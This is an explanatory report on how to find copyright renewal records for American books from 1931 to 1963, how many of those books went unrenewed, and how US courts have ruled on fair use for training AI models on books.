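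Records from 1978 onward are electronic and are now in the Copyright Public Records System, which replaced the older online catalogue in June 2025 (U.S. Copyright Office, 2025). They include renewals for books from 1951 to 1963 and for some from 1950. The system also has 3.8 million registration applications from 1898 to 1945, but none can be a renewal of a book from 1931 or later, because those renewals began in 1958. For books from 1931 to 1949, searchers depend on scanned pages and on transcriptions made by others.

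Stanford University's libraries launched the best-known transcription, the Copyright Renewal Database, in 2007. It lists renewals from 1950 to 1992 for books registered from 1923 to 1963. It has no original registrations and no renewals for magazines, pictures or other classes of work.

NYPL added the original registrations. A contractor turned the scanned book volumes into structured text, and the library built a search page that shows each registration next to any renewal it could match. The page covers registrations from 1923 to 1969 and renewals up to 1991. It omits the separate volumes that listed pamphlets until 1953, and NYPL's *About this project* calls its search results "far from definitive".

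| Record | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Catalog of Copyright Entries, as scans | Registrations and renewals of all classes, 1891 to 1978 | One search across all volumes; details such as the claimant's address |
| Copyright Public Records System | Registrations and renewals from 1978 | Renewals filed before 1978, including all those for books from 1931 to 1949 |
| Stanford's Copyright Renewal Database | Book renewals, 1950 to 1992 | Original registrations; renewals in other classes |
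| NYPL's search page | Registrations from the book volumes, 1923 to 1969; renewals to 1991 | Registrations from the pamphlet volumes, 1923 to 1953 |

### Why an empty search proves less than a match

A matching renewal record is usually enough to show that a book was renewed, but an empty search result may only mean that the searcher missed the record. In Vice's *Librarians Are Finding Thousands of Books No Longer Protected by Copyright Law*, Greg Cram, a copyright specialist at NYPL, says the searches take a long time and turn up many false positives, and that he hopes to show that no record exists.

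Searching by the original registration number avoids the problem of changed titles, but numbers can be duplicated or misread. The Copyright Office restarted its numbering in 1947, so a number such as A41904 can belong to more than one book. A program has to match both the number and the registration date, according to *cce renewals*, the notes to NYPL's renewal data. Carlstone and colleagues found that even within 1932, the Office gave the same number to two unrelated books, Dane Coolidge's *Sheriff Killer* and Samuel Crowther's *Your Money*. Text-recognition software also confuses 0, 3, 6 and 8 when the printing is faint.

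A program searching Stanford's renewal database can miss renewals that are in it. In 1958 two publishers renewed a 28-volume legal work, the 1930 supplement to *Ruling Case Law*. The database has all 28 renewals but lists each under the first volume's registration number, so a program that matches by number will treat the other 27 volumes as unrenewed. The record for Angela Thirkell's *The Demon in the House* has a different error. The book received an interim registration in October 1934, after it came out abroad, and a full American one in March 1935. Stanford's record combines the later number with the earlier date, so a program that checks both will miss the renewal, though a person searching by title will find it.

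### Looking up a renewed book

Patricia Highsmith's novel *Strangers on a Train* has a clear pair of records. A search would go like this:

1. Find the original registration. The Catalog lists the novel as published by Harper, at 299 pages, with the number A41904 and the date 15 March 1950.
2. Work out when the owner could renew. For this 1950 book, the window ran from 15 March 1977 to the end of 1978, so the renewal could be in the 1977 Catalog or in the electronic records for 1978.
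3. Search both. The 1977 records contain renewal R663598, which Highsmith filed as the author on 6 June 1977.
4. Compare the two entries. The renewal cites A41904 and 15 March 1950, so it belongs to this book, which stays in copyright until the end of 2045.

Renewals for books from 1951 or later can be searched in the Copyright Public Records System, but a simple search can return too many results. The Online Books Page uses *The Catcher in the Rye* as an example. Typing in the title gave 50,000 results, the most the system will show. Searching for the exact phrase in titles gave 148. Adding "Salinger" in any name field cut the list to 10, and filtering for renewals left one, RE0000018341, dated 22 January 1979.

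Searching for Salinger under "Author" instead of "All Names" gave no results, because the record lists him only as the copyright claimant. Someone who ran only that search could have wrongly concluded that the copyright in *The Catcher in the Rye* was never renewed.

### Looking up an unrenewed book

If nobody renewed a book's copyright, a search for its renewal record has no clear stopping point. Suppose a publisher released a novel called *The Long Orchard* (an invented title) on 14 September 1948, and nobody filed a renewal.

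1. Find the registration. It should be in the 1948 book volumes, but entries often appeared a year or two late, so the 1949 and 1950 volumes need checking too. The Office also put some books, including children's books, in its pamphlet volumes. If the publisher did not register the novel in 1948, the registration might be in the Catalog for 1975 or 1976, because an owner could file it together with the renewal.
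2. Search the transcriptions. The renewal would date from between 14 September 1975 and 14 September 1976. The searcher looks for the registration number and date in NYPL's data, then for the author and title in Stanford's.
3. Read the scanned pages, since the transcriptions contain errors. The Online Books Page advises looking under both author and title in the January to June and July to December lists. For this novel that means the lists for 1975 and 1976, and also those for 1977 in case the Office was late in publishing the entry.
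4. Check other classes. The renewal might be under periodicals, and a magazine version or the artwork might have its own.
5. Look for a later edition. If a publisher reissued the novel after 1976, the copyright page might mention a renewal. The author's estate or the last publisher might also know.

A searcher who followed all five steps would find nothing for *The Long Orchard*. That would be good evidence that nobody renewed its copyright, but the searcher would have no document confirming it.

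The Copyright Office will also search its own files for a fee. In January 2026 it charged $200 an hour with a two-hour minimum, so a search cost at least $400. That might suit a publisher planning to reissue one novel, but at that rate a developer with 100,000 unrenewed books would pay at least $40 million.

### HathiTrust's reviewers

HathiTrust has had librarians check these books one at a time since 2008. *How Large Is the "Public Domain"?* (Wilkin, 2017) describes the method. A reviewer looks at a scan of the book, uses search tools that include Stanford's database, and decides whether the book is in copyright or in the public domain. A second reviewer at another institution then checks the same book. If they agree, the system records the result and the reason. Otherwise, an expert decides. The project paid the Copyright Office to research samples of its decisions, and the accuracy rate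 eventually exceeded 99%.

By early 2016 the reviewers had checked about 300,000 American books from 1923 to 1963. They found that about half were in the public domain and about 16% were in copyright because of a renewal. They could not settle the status of the rest, more than 30%, often because a book contained material that might have its own copyright. Of the 8,735 books from 1950, for example, 3,763 had no renewal, 103 had no copyright notice and 1,690 had a renewal. That leaves 3,179, or 36%, whose status is unsettled.

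The share of publications found to be in the public domain was higher in later figures. *It's No Secret* (Hall and Cram, 2019) reports that HathiTrust had reviewed 506,989 US publications and found 59.7% of them to be in the public domain. Part of the rise probably comes from state government documents, which the programme was also reviewing by then. HathiTrust's *Copyright Review Program* reports that about 70% of these were in the public domain.

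The University of California reports that by October 2022, reviewers had completed more than 800,000 reviews of books published before 1964 and opened more than 218,000 of those books to readers. Each book normally gets two reviews. If the 800,000 figure counts them separately, reviewers had checked about 400,000 books and opened a little over half, similar to what Wilkin found.

When the programme reached its millionth item in June 2022, it had used more than 80,000 hours of staff time from member libraries (HathiTrust, 2022), or about five minutes an item. In 2024 the reviewers opened 27,000 items and found 5,700 still in copyright, according to HathiTrust's *Public Domain Champions* (2025).

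Their work also gave readers some books decades early. Two weeks before works from 1930 left copyright on 1 January 2026, HathiTrust had already opened more than 20,000 items from that year, according to Everybody's Libraries, a blog by the editor of The Online Books Page. Many were open because reviewers had found no renewal. More than 50,000 others stayed closed until the new year.

AI datasets now depend on these decisions too. *Institutional Books* (2026), a collection of text from scanned books, includes only volumes that HathiTrust lists as free to use. It warns that copyright determinations are "occasionally subject to error".

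### Matching the records by computer

A developer with several hundred thousand books would rather compare the two lists automatically. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (Baack, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to do this by EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group that wanted the books for a training dataset called the Common Pile. EleutherAI used NYPL's transcribed registrations and renewals and tried to match each registration to a renewal. A flowchart of the process divides the books into those EleutherAI clearly has to exclude, those that need more investigation and those it believes to be in the public domain.

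Some renewal entries are unbroken runs of text, with no separate fields for title, author, number and date. A language model from Nous Research, an AI company, extracted these details. EleutherAI tested the model on entries whose details it already had in separate fields:

| Detail | Extracted correctly |
|---|---|
| Registration number | 97.20% |
| Title | 96.58% |
| Author | 90.25% |
| Date | 87.66% |

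Baack and colleagues argue that a wrong author or date cannot make a renewed book look like it is in the public domain, because that happens only if the model gets both the title and the registration number wrong. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, the chance of both is 3.42% multiplied by 2.80%, which they give as 0.09%, or about 380 of the 424,059 books.

The independence assumption is doubtful because a badly transcribed entry can have errors in both the title and the number. In the worst case, where every entry with a wrong number also has a wrong title, the rate would be 2.8%, or nearly 12,000 books. The argument about dates also holds only if the program accepts a match when the dates disagree, but NYPL requires both the number and the date to match because numbers repeat. The estimate covers only the model's mistakes, not typing errors in the Catalog or renewals under another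 title.

For the books that needed more investigation, EleutherAI tried using a language model to judge ambiguous matches, and in preliminary experiments it was right 98.6% of the time. A current model would probably do better, but it could not find a renewal that is missing from the transcription.

The process produced a list of about 500,000 books that EleutherAI believed to be in the public domain. That is more than the roughly 424,000 unrenewed books from 1929 to 1963 implied by NYPL's figures. Some of the extra titles may well be pamphlets, because the Catalog stopped listing pamphlets separately in the middle of 1953. Baack and colleagues do not report testing the list against human reviewers' decisions, though HathiTrust's results would make such a test possible. They also did not know how many of the books had been scanned.

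The unrenewed books do not seem to have made it into the first full release. The section on public-domain books in *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) lists books published before 1929, books digitised by the Library of Congress and books from Project Gutenberg, but no separate set of unrenewed books. *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films* (2026) describes a similar approach to finding public-domain films. Researchers extracted registrations and renewals from the Catalog and the Copyright Office's online system, and also had to consider renewals of the screenplays and other works behind the films.

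Relying on uploaders' descriptions is much riskier. The Internet Archive asked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI datasets, to remove a collection of supposedly public-domain books because the person who posted it had relied on incomplete metadata.

### How many owners renewed

Published estimates of the share of books renewed run from 7% to 33%, mostly because they count different things.

The lowest estimate, 7%, comes from a 1961 study for Congress by Barbara Ringer of the Copyright Office. She compared the 57,065 works registered in Class A, the class for books, in the year to June 1932 with the 3,942 renewals that followed 28 years later. Many people have since repeated 7% as the renewal rate for books, or concluded that 93% of books from 1923 to 1963 are free to use.

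Most Class A registrations were not for books. Wilkin found that the total included 26,995 pamphlets and leaflets, 10,489 contributions to newspapers and magazines, and more than 6,000 registrations for works first published abroad. Only 13,460 were what the Office called "books proper". If every renewal had been for one of these books, their renewal rate would have been 29%. Ringer wrote that renewals were becoming more common, so a rate for 1932 is weak evidence of the rate for 1960.

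Carlstone and colleagues went back to the 1932 entries. The same registration class covered *Brave New World* and a tobacco advertisement, so they began with the Catalog's volume for what the Office called "important books", which had 9,004 American entries. They matched these by registration number against Stanford's renewals and found that owners had renewed 2,489, or 28%. Some real books were in the pamphlet volume, so they also compared all the renewals with the Office's totals for "books proper". This gave a renewal rate of 26% using one fiscal year's registrations and 33% using the next year's.

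NYPL's *U.S. Copyright History 1923–1964* later provided the first count across the whole period. It reports about 642,000 registrations, of which owners renewed 162,000, or 25%. For 1932 alone, the library's rate is 21%, lower than the 28% that Carlstone and colleagues found in the book volume, mainly because they excluded foreign-language books and the library did not. Including those 2,488 books would lower their rate to about 22%, close to the library's.

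Part of the library's total is an estimate. The Catalog merged pamphlets with books in 1953, so the library could no longer count unrenewed books directly. For 1953 to 1963, it counted the renewals and estimated the number of unrenewed books by assuming that owners still renewed 27% of books, the average for 1946 to 1952.

HathiTrust's figures differ because its reviewers looked at books in research libraries, not at registrations. The 16% is a share of all the books they reviewed, including those whose status they could not determine. Among the books whose status they did determine, about 24% had a renewal, close to NYPL's figure. The comparison is rough because a renewal number in HathiTrust's data may belong to an earlier edition or to a short story inside the book, according to HathiTrust's *Available Indexes*.

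| Estimate | What it counts | Share renewed |
|---|---|---|
| Ringer | All Class A registrations in the year to June 1932, including pamphlets and articles | 7% |
| Carlstone and colleagues, "important books" | American entries in the 1932 book volume | 28% |
| Carlstone and colleagues, "books proper" | The Office's own totals for books, fiscal years 1932 and 1933 | 26% to 33% |
| NYPL | Registrations from 1923 to 1963, partly estimated after 1952 | 25% |
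| HathiTrust, as reported by Wilkin | American books from 1923 to 1963 in research libraries, including undetermined cases | 16% |

For 1931 to 1963, the library's table adds up to about 547,000 registrations. Owners renewed about 146,000 of them, or 27%, and let about 401,000 lapse.

Some of those 401,000 books are still protected, for instance because they were first published abroad or reprint older material. Hall and Cram describe a check of 1,946 unrenewed registrations for books that HathiTrust had not yet opened. For 25%, the catalogue record already suggested that the book was unlikely to be in the public domain, often because it had a foreign publisher. Another 42% had already been reviewed, and reviewers had either opened them or run into complications. The remaining third were waiting for review or new to HathiTrust. The sample probably overstates how often unrenewed books have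 complications, because it left out those HathiTrust had already opened.

Books that were never registered have the opposite effect. They could not be renewed, and every count of registrations omits them, so the renewal rate for all books is lower than the rate for registered books. It is unclear how many there were. Wilkin notes that WorldCat, a shared library catalogue, lists 55,657 American books from 1932, while the Catalog's book volume has about 9,000. Some of that gap must be pamphlets and other items that librarians catalogued as books.

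HathiTrust's reviewers confirmed that about half the books they checked were in the public domain, and many of those whose status they could not determine probably are too. NYPL's count suggests that nearly three-quarters of the books registered from 1931 to 1963 were not renewed. The public-domain share of a large collection of American books from those years is probably between these two figures, but it will depend on which years the collection covers. By NYPL's count, owners renewed 20% of books from 1931 and 35% of those from 1942.

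## Whether training on copyrighted books is fair use

A developer that trains on a renewed book from 1950, or on almost any American book published since 1964, needs either the owner's permission or fair use. Federal courts have ruled on that defence for AI training three times. Two judges in San Francisco ruled for AI developers in the same week of June 2025, and an appeals court in Philadelphia ruled against an AI developer in September 2026. All three rulings concerned summary judgment, in which a judge decides a question without a trial because the evidence leaves no real dispute about the facts that matter.

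The San Francisco judges agreed that training a chatbot's model is transformative. They disagreed about which losses to authors count as market harm.

### Training copies in Bartz v. Anthropic

Judge Alsup ruled first, on 23 June 2025. *From Books to Bots* (2025), a guide to the decision by the law firm Ropes & Gray, separates the three practices that the plaintiff authors challenged: training language models, scanning purchased print books, and keeping a library of pirated ones. His ruling on training was the most favourable any AI developer has had from a US court.

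Alsup called the purpose of the training copies "spectacularly" transformative. The authors wrote their books for people to read, while Anthropic used them to find statistical relationships between pieces of text so that a model could write something new. The authors objected that Claude was learning from their creative expression. Alsup replied that people do the same, and that nobody makes them pay each time they remember a book or draw on it in their own writing. He also relied on the authors not having alleged any infringing outputs, and said a case with such outputs would be different.

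The nature of the books counted against Anthropic, which had chosen them for their expressive qualities. The amount it copied counted in its favour, even though it copied every book whole. According to *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, a summary in the U.S. Copyright Office's index of fair use cases, Alsup accepted that Anthropic needed a great deal of good writing, though not any particular book, and none of the copies reached the public.

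The authors claimed market harm from competition with books that AI systems can write and from the loss of fees they could have charged for training licences. Alsup compared the first claim to complaining that "training schoolchildren to write well" would produce an explosion of competing works, and said that copyright law does not protect authors from that kind of competition. He also held that the law did not entitle them to the market for training licences.

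Copyright owners disliked almost all of this. The Copyright Alliance, a trade group for owners, complained in *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* that Alsup had glossed over market harm, though it was happier with his ruling on the pirated books.

### The pirated library in Bartz

Anthropic downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites before it began buying print copies in bulk. Alsup treated Anthropic's library as a separate use from training, so he assessed the pirated copies on their own and found that all four factors weighed against fair use.

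Judge Alsup doubted that any later use could excuse pirating a book that the developer could have bought. *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) quotes him calling such piracy "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if the developer trained on the copy at once and then discarded it. But he expressly declined to decide the case on that rule. He relied on the narrower facts that Anthropic wanted a permanent library of "all the books in the world" and kept pirated copies even after deciding that it would never train on them again.

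Anthropic cited older cases in which video game companies had copied a console maker's software to learn how to make compatible games. Loeb & Loeb's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) explains that these cases did not help Anthropic because those companies had bought the game cartridges they copied.

Alsup therefore sent the piracy claims to trial, but Anthropic settled them for $1.5 billion. Because of the settlement, no appeals court reviewed his ruling on training.

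### Kadrey v. Meta

Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025) two days after Alsup's ruling. Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelist Junot Díaz, had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Meta had first tried to license books, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. But authors often held the training rights themselves, some publishers did not reply, and only one named a price. In spring 2023, after escalating the question to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on books from Library Genesis, a pirate site. It downloaded at least 666 copies of the plaintiffs' books.

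Chhabria found the training highly transformative. People read the plaintiffs' books for entertainment or education, whereas they use Llama to edit emails, translate passages or write code. Some law professors, in a brief supporting the plaintiffs, argued that a model reads a book just as a person does, so the purpose is the same. Alsup had used nearly the same comparison in Anthropic's favor. Chhabria rejected the comparison because a model learns by predicting a missing word, checking the answer and adjusting itself, billions or trillions of times, which is not how people read. Meta expected its AI products to bring in between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years. He thought this commercial motive mattered, but not enough to turn the first factor against Meta.

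Meta argued that the second factor should favour it because it wanted only the "functional elements" of the books, such as word order and grammar. Chhabria answered that word order, word choice and syntax are how writers express ideas. He said that Google's searchable database of scanned books would work equally well on gibberish, whereas a language model needs good prose. He found that the second factor favoured the authors but said that it seldom decides a case. The amount of copying favoured Meta, since training on a whole book does more for a model than training on half of it.

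Chhabria also disagreed with Alsup about piracy. He reasoned that calling the downloads piracy assumed they were unlawful, which is the question fair use is meant to decide. He treated the downloading as a step towards training and judged it by that purpose. He gave the example of a researcher who downloads books from a pirate site to write an article about pirate sites, which he said would almost certainly be fair use. The source could still have mattered if Meta's downloads had helped the pirate sites, for example by earning them advertising money, but the authors offered no evidence of that. The ruling did not cover their separate claim that Meta had uploaded parts of their books to other people while downloading them.

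The two judges would probably have disagreed about a company that downloads a pirated novel, trains on it and deletes it. Alsup's remarks suggest that the company has infringed, while Chhabria's reasoning suggests that the result depends on the market for the novel.

### The market dilution argument

Chhabria thought the fourth factor was the most important, and he identified three ways in which training might harm the market for a book. The model might reproduce the book, which Llama could not do to any useful extent. The author might lose licence fees, which he held did not count. Or the model might help to fill the market with competing books that copy nothing protected. He called this market dilution, and his argument for it has five steps:

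1. *Models can produce competing works in huge numbers.* He assumed that people can use a language model, or soon will be able to, to write books in a tiny fraction of the usual time. One of the authors' experts had cited reports of AI-written books flooding Amazon.
2. *Some readers will take these instead of books by people.* This depends on the book. Readers who want Agatha Christie will still buy Agatha Christie, but the next Agatha Christie might never get noticed. Gardening guides, romances and spy novels are more exposed than a celebrity's memoir.
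3. *Training on copyrighted books makes the model better at writing them.* The right comparison is with a model trained without copyrighted books, not with a world that has no language models. Chhabria thought that a model limited to public-domain books would lag significantly behind.
4. *Lost sales of this kind count legally.* The Supreme Court has said that the only relevant harm is substitution, as opposed to, say, a bad review that kills demand. A reader who buys an AI-written romance in place of a human-written one has made a substitution, even though the new book infringes nothing.
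5. *The losses can be large enough to outweigh a transformative purpose.* One imitator does an author little damage. A tool that can generate millions of competing works might remove the incentive to write.

Chhabria concluded that authors with better evidence would often win. He wrote that using books to teach children to write is "not remotely like" using them to build a product that lets one person generate countless competing works.

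Alsup objects to the fourth step. Copyright has never protected an author from a rival who learned the craft by reading the author's books, and it leaves ideas, styles and genres free for everyone to use. In his view, lawful competition remains lawful even when the number of competitors is enormous. Meta made a similar point by citing the video game cases, in which companies copied console makers' code and went on to sell rival games. Chhabria replied that those games gained nothing from the creative expression in the code, whereas a language model writes better because of the creative expression in its training books.

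Alsup's view fits the older cases better. Chhabria admitted that this kind of harm had never made a difference before, but argued that no earlier technology could cause so much of it. That is a reasonable argument for extending the law, and the Supreme Court has said that fair use should take account of significant changes in technology. But judges would then face the hard question of how much competition from non-infringing books is too much, since some must be acceptable.

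The third step may be the hardest to prove. An author would need evidence of how much worse a model would write without copyrighted books, and the developer holds most of that evidence. Each author also owns only a few of the books, and removing one novel from the training set would not make the flood any smaller. Courts can partly address this problem because they ask what would happen if the defendant's kind of copying became widespread, which lets them count many small contributions together.

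The thirteen authors did not mention market dilution in their complaint or in their own motion, but Chhabria kept raising it at the hearing, according to Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025). The authors had no evidence that Llama could write whole books, that such books competed with theirs, or that their sales had fallen. Meta's expert found no visible effect on their sales shortly after Llama 3's release. Although Meta had the burden of proving fair use, Chhabria held that the authors could not rebut that evidence with speculation.

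He said his ruling meant only that "these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments" and failed to support the right one, not that Meta's training was lawful. Although Meta won, his decision contains the most detailed judicial argument against its position.

### The Copyright Office's report

The Copyright Office had endorsed the market dilution theory six weeks earlier, in a pre-publication part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* released on 9 May 2025. It acknowledged that this was "uncharted territory", but reasoned that the statute does not limit the kinds of effect on a work's market that count. It also used romance novels as its example, saying that if AI systems put thousands of new ones on sale, people will probably buy fewer of the human-written ones that the systems trained on.

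On the first factor, the Office thought that training a general-purpose model on a large and varied collection would often be transformative, but that the degree depends on what the developer does with the model. Training is most transformative when the model is for research, and least when it is built to produce close substitutes for its training data. The Office rejected the comparison with human learning that Alsup later adopted. It reasoned that a student who wants to learn from every book in a library cannot copy them all and call it fair use, and that people remember what they read imperfectly, while training starts from exact copies.

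The Copyright Office would count a developer's knowing use of pirated books against fair use, but would not let it decide the case. This position falls between those of the two judges. The Office expected some training to be fair use and some not. It warned most clearly against using huge numbers of copyrighted works commercially to produce competing material, especially when the developer obtained the works illegally.

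### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, gave the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. The case concerned a search engine for lawyers, not books or chatbots. Ross Intelligence, a start-up that has since closed, had built it to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service.

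Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short statements of each legal point in a court opinion, and link each one to the passage it comes from. Ross's search engine learned from them indirectly:

1. Ross hired a company called LegalEase, which wrote about 25,000 memos. Each had a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant.
2. The writers used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions. The passage they labelled "great" was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote.
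3. Ross put the memos into machine-readable form and trained its program to recognise which passages answer which questions.

Judge Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting in the Delaware trial court, compared 2,830 headnotes with the memos and the original opinions. For 2,243 of them, he found the copying so plain that no reasonable juror could doubt it. In February 2025 he ruled that the copying was not fair use. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not* reports that he gave the first and fourth factors to Thomson Reuters. He gave the second and third to Ross because headnotes are not very creative and Ross's users never saw them.

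The Third Circuit affirmed. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross had used them for a "highly similar purpose" while aiming to compete directly with Thomson Reuters. Ross's advertisements compared its service with Westlaw, its executives hoped it would be a substitute, and some law firms switched. Thomson Reuters had also trained its own AI search tool on the headnotes.

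Five months earlier, in ASTM v. UpCodes, the same court had found that a website was probably making fair use of technical standards it had copied word for word, because the standards had become part of building codes and the site was informing people of the law. According to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, Ross relied heavily on that decision at the hearing in June. But the owner of the standards had failed to prove lost business, and Ross's lawyer conceded that "at some level" his client's product and Westlaw were the same to a user.

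Montgomery-Reeves noted that Ross's system was not generative AI, since it produced no new expression and only returned passages from existing court opinions. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court emphasized this distinction, but that copyright lawyers expected immediate disputes over how far its reasoning extends. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, had already noted that the Ross case also differed from the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI because the copied material was less creative and the two products competed more directly.

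These differences make Ross a weak precedent against a developer that trains a general-purpose chatbot on novels, since novelists and chatbot developers sell different products. But Ross lost even though its users never saw a headnote, so developers can't always rely on the argument that their product doesn't show users the copied text. The decision would most help a publisher whose business is similar to the AI product, such as a publisher of reference books suing a company that trained a question-answering service on them.

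In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Authors Alliance called the decision a disservice to fair use and said that the court had got merger wrong. Merger is the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. Madigan (2026) took the opposite view for the Copyright Alliance in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Ross has until 28 December 2026 to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, or longer if it first asked the Third Circuit for a rehearing.

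### Whether lost licence fees count

Authors want courts to count lost licence fees from developers as market harm. This argument is circular because anyone who copies without permission has not paid for a licence. If the missing fee counted, the copyright owner would win the fourth factor in every case.

Courts have decided whether to count lost licence fees against a use by asking whether the use is transformative. In 2006 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, refused to count them against a history of the Grateful Dead that reproduced the band's concert posters at a small size, because the use was transformative. In 1994 the same court had counted them against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists photocopied journal articles for convenience. Publishers already sold photocopying licences through a clearing house, and the copies served the same purpose as the originals.

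Whether the judge found the use transformative explains much of the apparent conflict between the AI cases. Alsup and Chhabria found training transformative, so they refused to count lost fees for licensing books as training data. Bibas found that Ross's use was not transformative, and he counted the effect on a potential market for AI training data. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit lists data licensing among Bibas's reasons for deciding the fourth factor against Ross.

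On appeal, Thomson Reuters argued that Ross had harmed the market for its training material as well as for Westlaw itself. Mills (2026) reported in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* that the Third Circuit had ruled out fair use wherever a licensing market for the data exists or is emerging. That reading is probably too broad. Montgomery-Reeves summarised the holding as based on Ross's similar purpose and its competition with Westlaw, without mentioning licences. A month later, the Copyright Alliance cited the decision in a brief in another case, but only in its argument about transformative purpose and not in its argument about licensing markets, where a holding like the one Mills described would have been most useful.

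The Copyright Office proposed a more practical test, under which unlicensed training should count against developers who can get the licences they need. If the obstacles to licensing some kinds of work prove insurmountable, there is no working market to harm, and the fourth factor may favour fair use. This avoids some of the circularity because the result depends on which licences developers can buy, but the supply of licences depends partly on what courts decide. Developers have little reason to pay for something they may lawfully take, so a ruling in their favour would tend to keep the market small, and the small market would then seem to justify the ruling.

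Chhabria refused to count lost licence fees, but he thought a licensing market could develop. He wrote that if training on books is not fair use, developers will have to license them or use public-domain books, and publishers will collect the necessary rights from their authors and sell them in bulk. Given the money involved, he found it "ridiculous" to think that such a ruling would stop AI development.

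### The OpenAI cases in New York

The next important ruling may come from Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, who is handling copyright suits by authors, newspapers and others against OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. The defendants have asked him for summary judgment on fair use. On 29 October 2026, two non-parties filed briefs on the question and disagreed on nearly every point.

Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University whose article on market dilution Chhabria had discussed, wrote one of the two briefs. He formally supports neither side, though most of what he says would help OpenAI. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (Sag, 2026) argues that Bartz and Kadrey announced no new rule. Sag says that for two decades courts have allowed copying by machines when it does not pass an author's original expression on to a new audience, unless there is serious market harm. The other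 brief, filed by the Copyright Alliance in support of the plaintiffs, argues that OpenAI is trying to turn a series of fact-specific decisions into a general permission.

| Question | Sag | Copyright Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Is training transformative? | Highly, judging by what the model produces in realistic use | No, and it would not decide the case if it were |
| Do earlier cases on search engines and software help developers? | Yes, they established the principle | No, they had different facts, and a 2023 Supreme Court decision undermined them |
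| Do lost licence fees count? | No | Yes, and the market for training licences is already robust |
| Does commercial motive matter? | Hardly at all, when the use is highly transformative | Yes |
| Does it matter if the developer used pirated copies? | Perhaps, but only as a form of market harm | Yes, heavily |

In the 2023 decision, Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith, the foundation had licensed Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince to a magazine. Warhol had based it on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, who also licensed her pictures to magazines. The Supreme Court held that the two uses shared substantially the same purpose and that this counted against the foundation, even though Warhol had changed the picture. The decision makes it harder to win a fair use case by showing that the new work adds something to the original. It probably hurts AI developers less than the Copyright Alliance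 hopes, because Chhabria applied it in detail and still found that training a chatbot has a different purpose from a novel.

The Copyright Alliance cites licensing deals including those between The New York Times and Amazon, Axel Springer and OpenAI, and Getty Images and Perplexity. These show that developers will pay for some material, but nearly all the deals it names are for news, pictures or music. The only book publisher among them is Princeton University Press, which made an agreement with Cashmere in August 2026. Sag argues that many deals pay for access to material, or for avoiding a lawsuit, and so do not establish that developers need permission to train. A developer might pay to reach a newspaper archive behind a paywall, for example, but needs no such deal for a used paperback, which anyone can buy. Sag also thinks that licensing at the scale of the internet is impossible, but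 that argument is weaker for books, which usually have a named publisher and author.

Sag rejects market dilution as a speculative, collective harm that fits badly with a law of individual rights, but he accepts that what he calls "indirect expressive substitution" may count in appropriate circumstances. Chhabria had cited Sag's 2024 article for the view that only infringing outputs matter, so the brief seems to soften that position. Sag also accepts that lawful access may be relevant to market harm, although he disagrees with Alsup that acquiring the books is a separate use. A developer that bought its books would have a stronger case than OpenAI under either approach.

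### The decisions by factor

In the table, "for" means that the factor favoured fair use. The entries for Ross are from Bibas's ruling, which the Third Circuit affirmed.

| Decision | Purpose | Nature of the work | Amount copied | Market harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartz, training copies | For | Against | For | For | Fair use |
| Bartz, pirated library | Against | Against | Against | Against | Not fair use |
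| Kadrey, training copies | For | Against | For | For, for lack of evidence | Fair use |
| Ross, headnotes | Against | For | For | Against | Not fair use |

Only the Ross decision binds other courts. Federal trial judges in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands must follow it, and so must later panels of the Third Circuit. Bartz and Kadrey are trial court rulings, which other judges may follow or ignore, even in the same courthouse. Kadrey was not a class action, so it decided the training claims of only thirteen authors.

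Stein does not have to follow any of them, but he must follow the Supreme Court and the Second Circuit. The Second Circuit's decisions include the Texaco and Grateful Dead cases and Authors Guild v. Google, which allowed Google to scan millions of library books for its search engine.

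## Fair use and the renewed books of 1931 to 1963

E. B. White's *Charlotte's Web* came out in 1952. Its copyright was renewed, so it lasts until the end of 2047, and parents still buy the book. *Barge Traffic on the Upper Ohio*, an invented example, is a monograph that an economist published with a small press in 1948. His widow renewed the copyright in 1976, so it lasts until the end of 2043. The book went out of print in the 1950s, the press has closed, the widow has died, and there is no trace of who inherited the rights. The book is now an orphan work, meaning that it is still in copyright but nobody can identify or find the owner.

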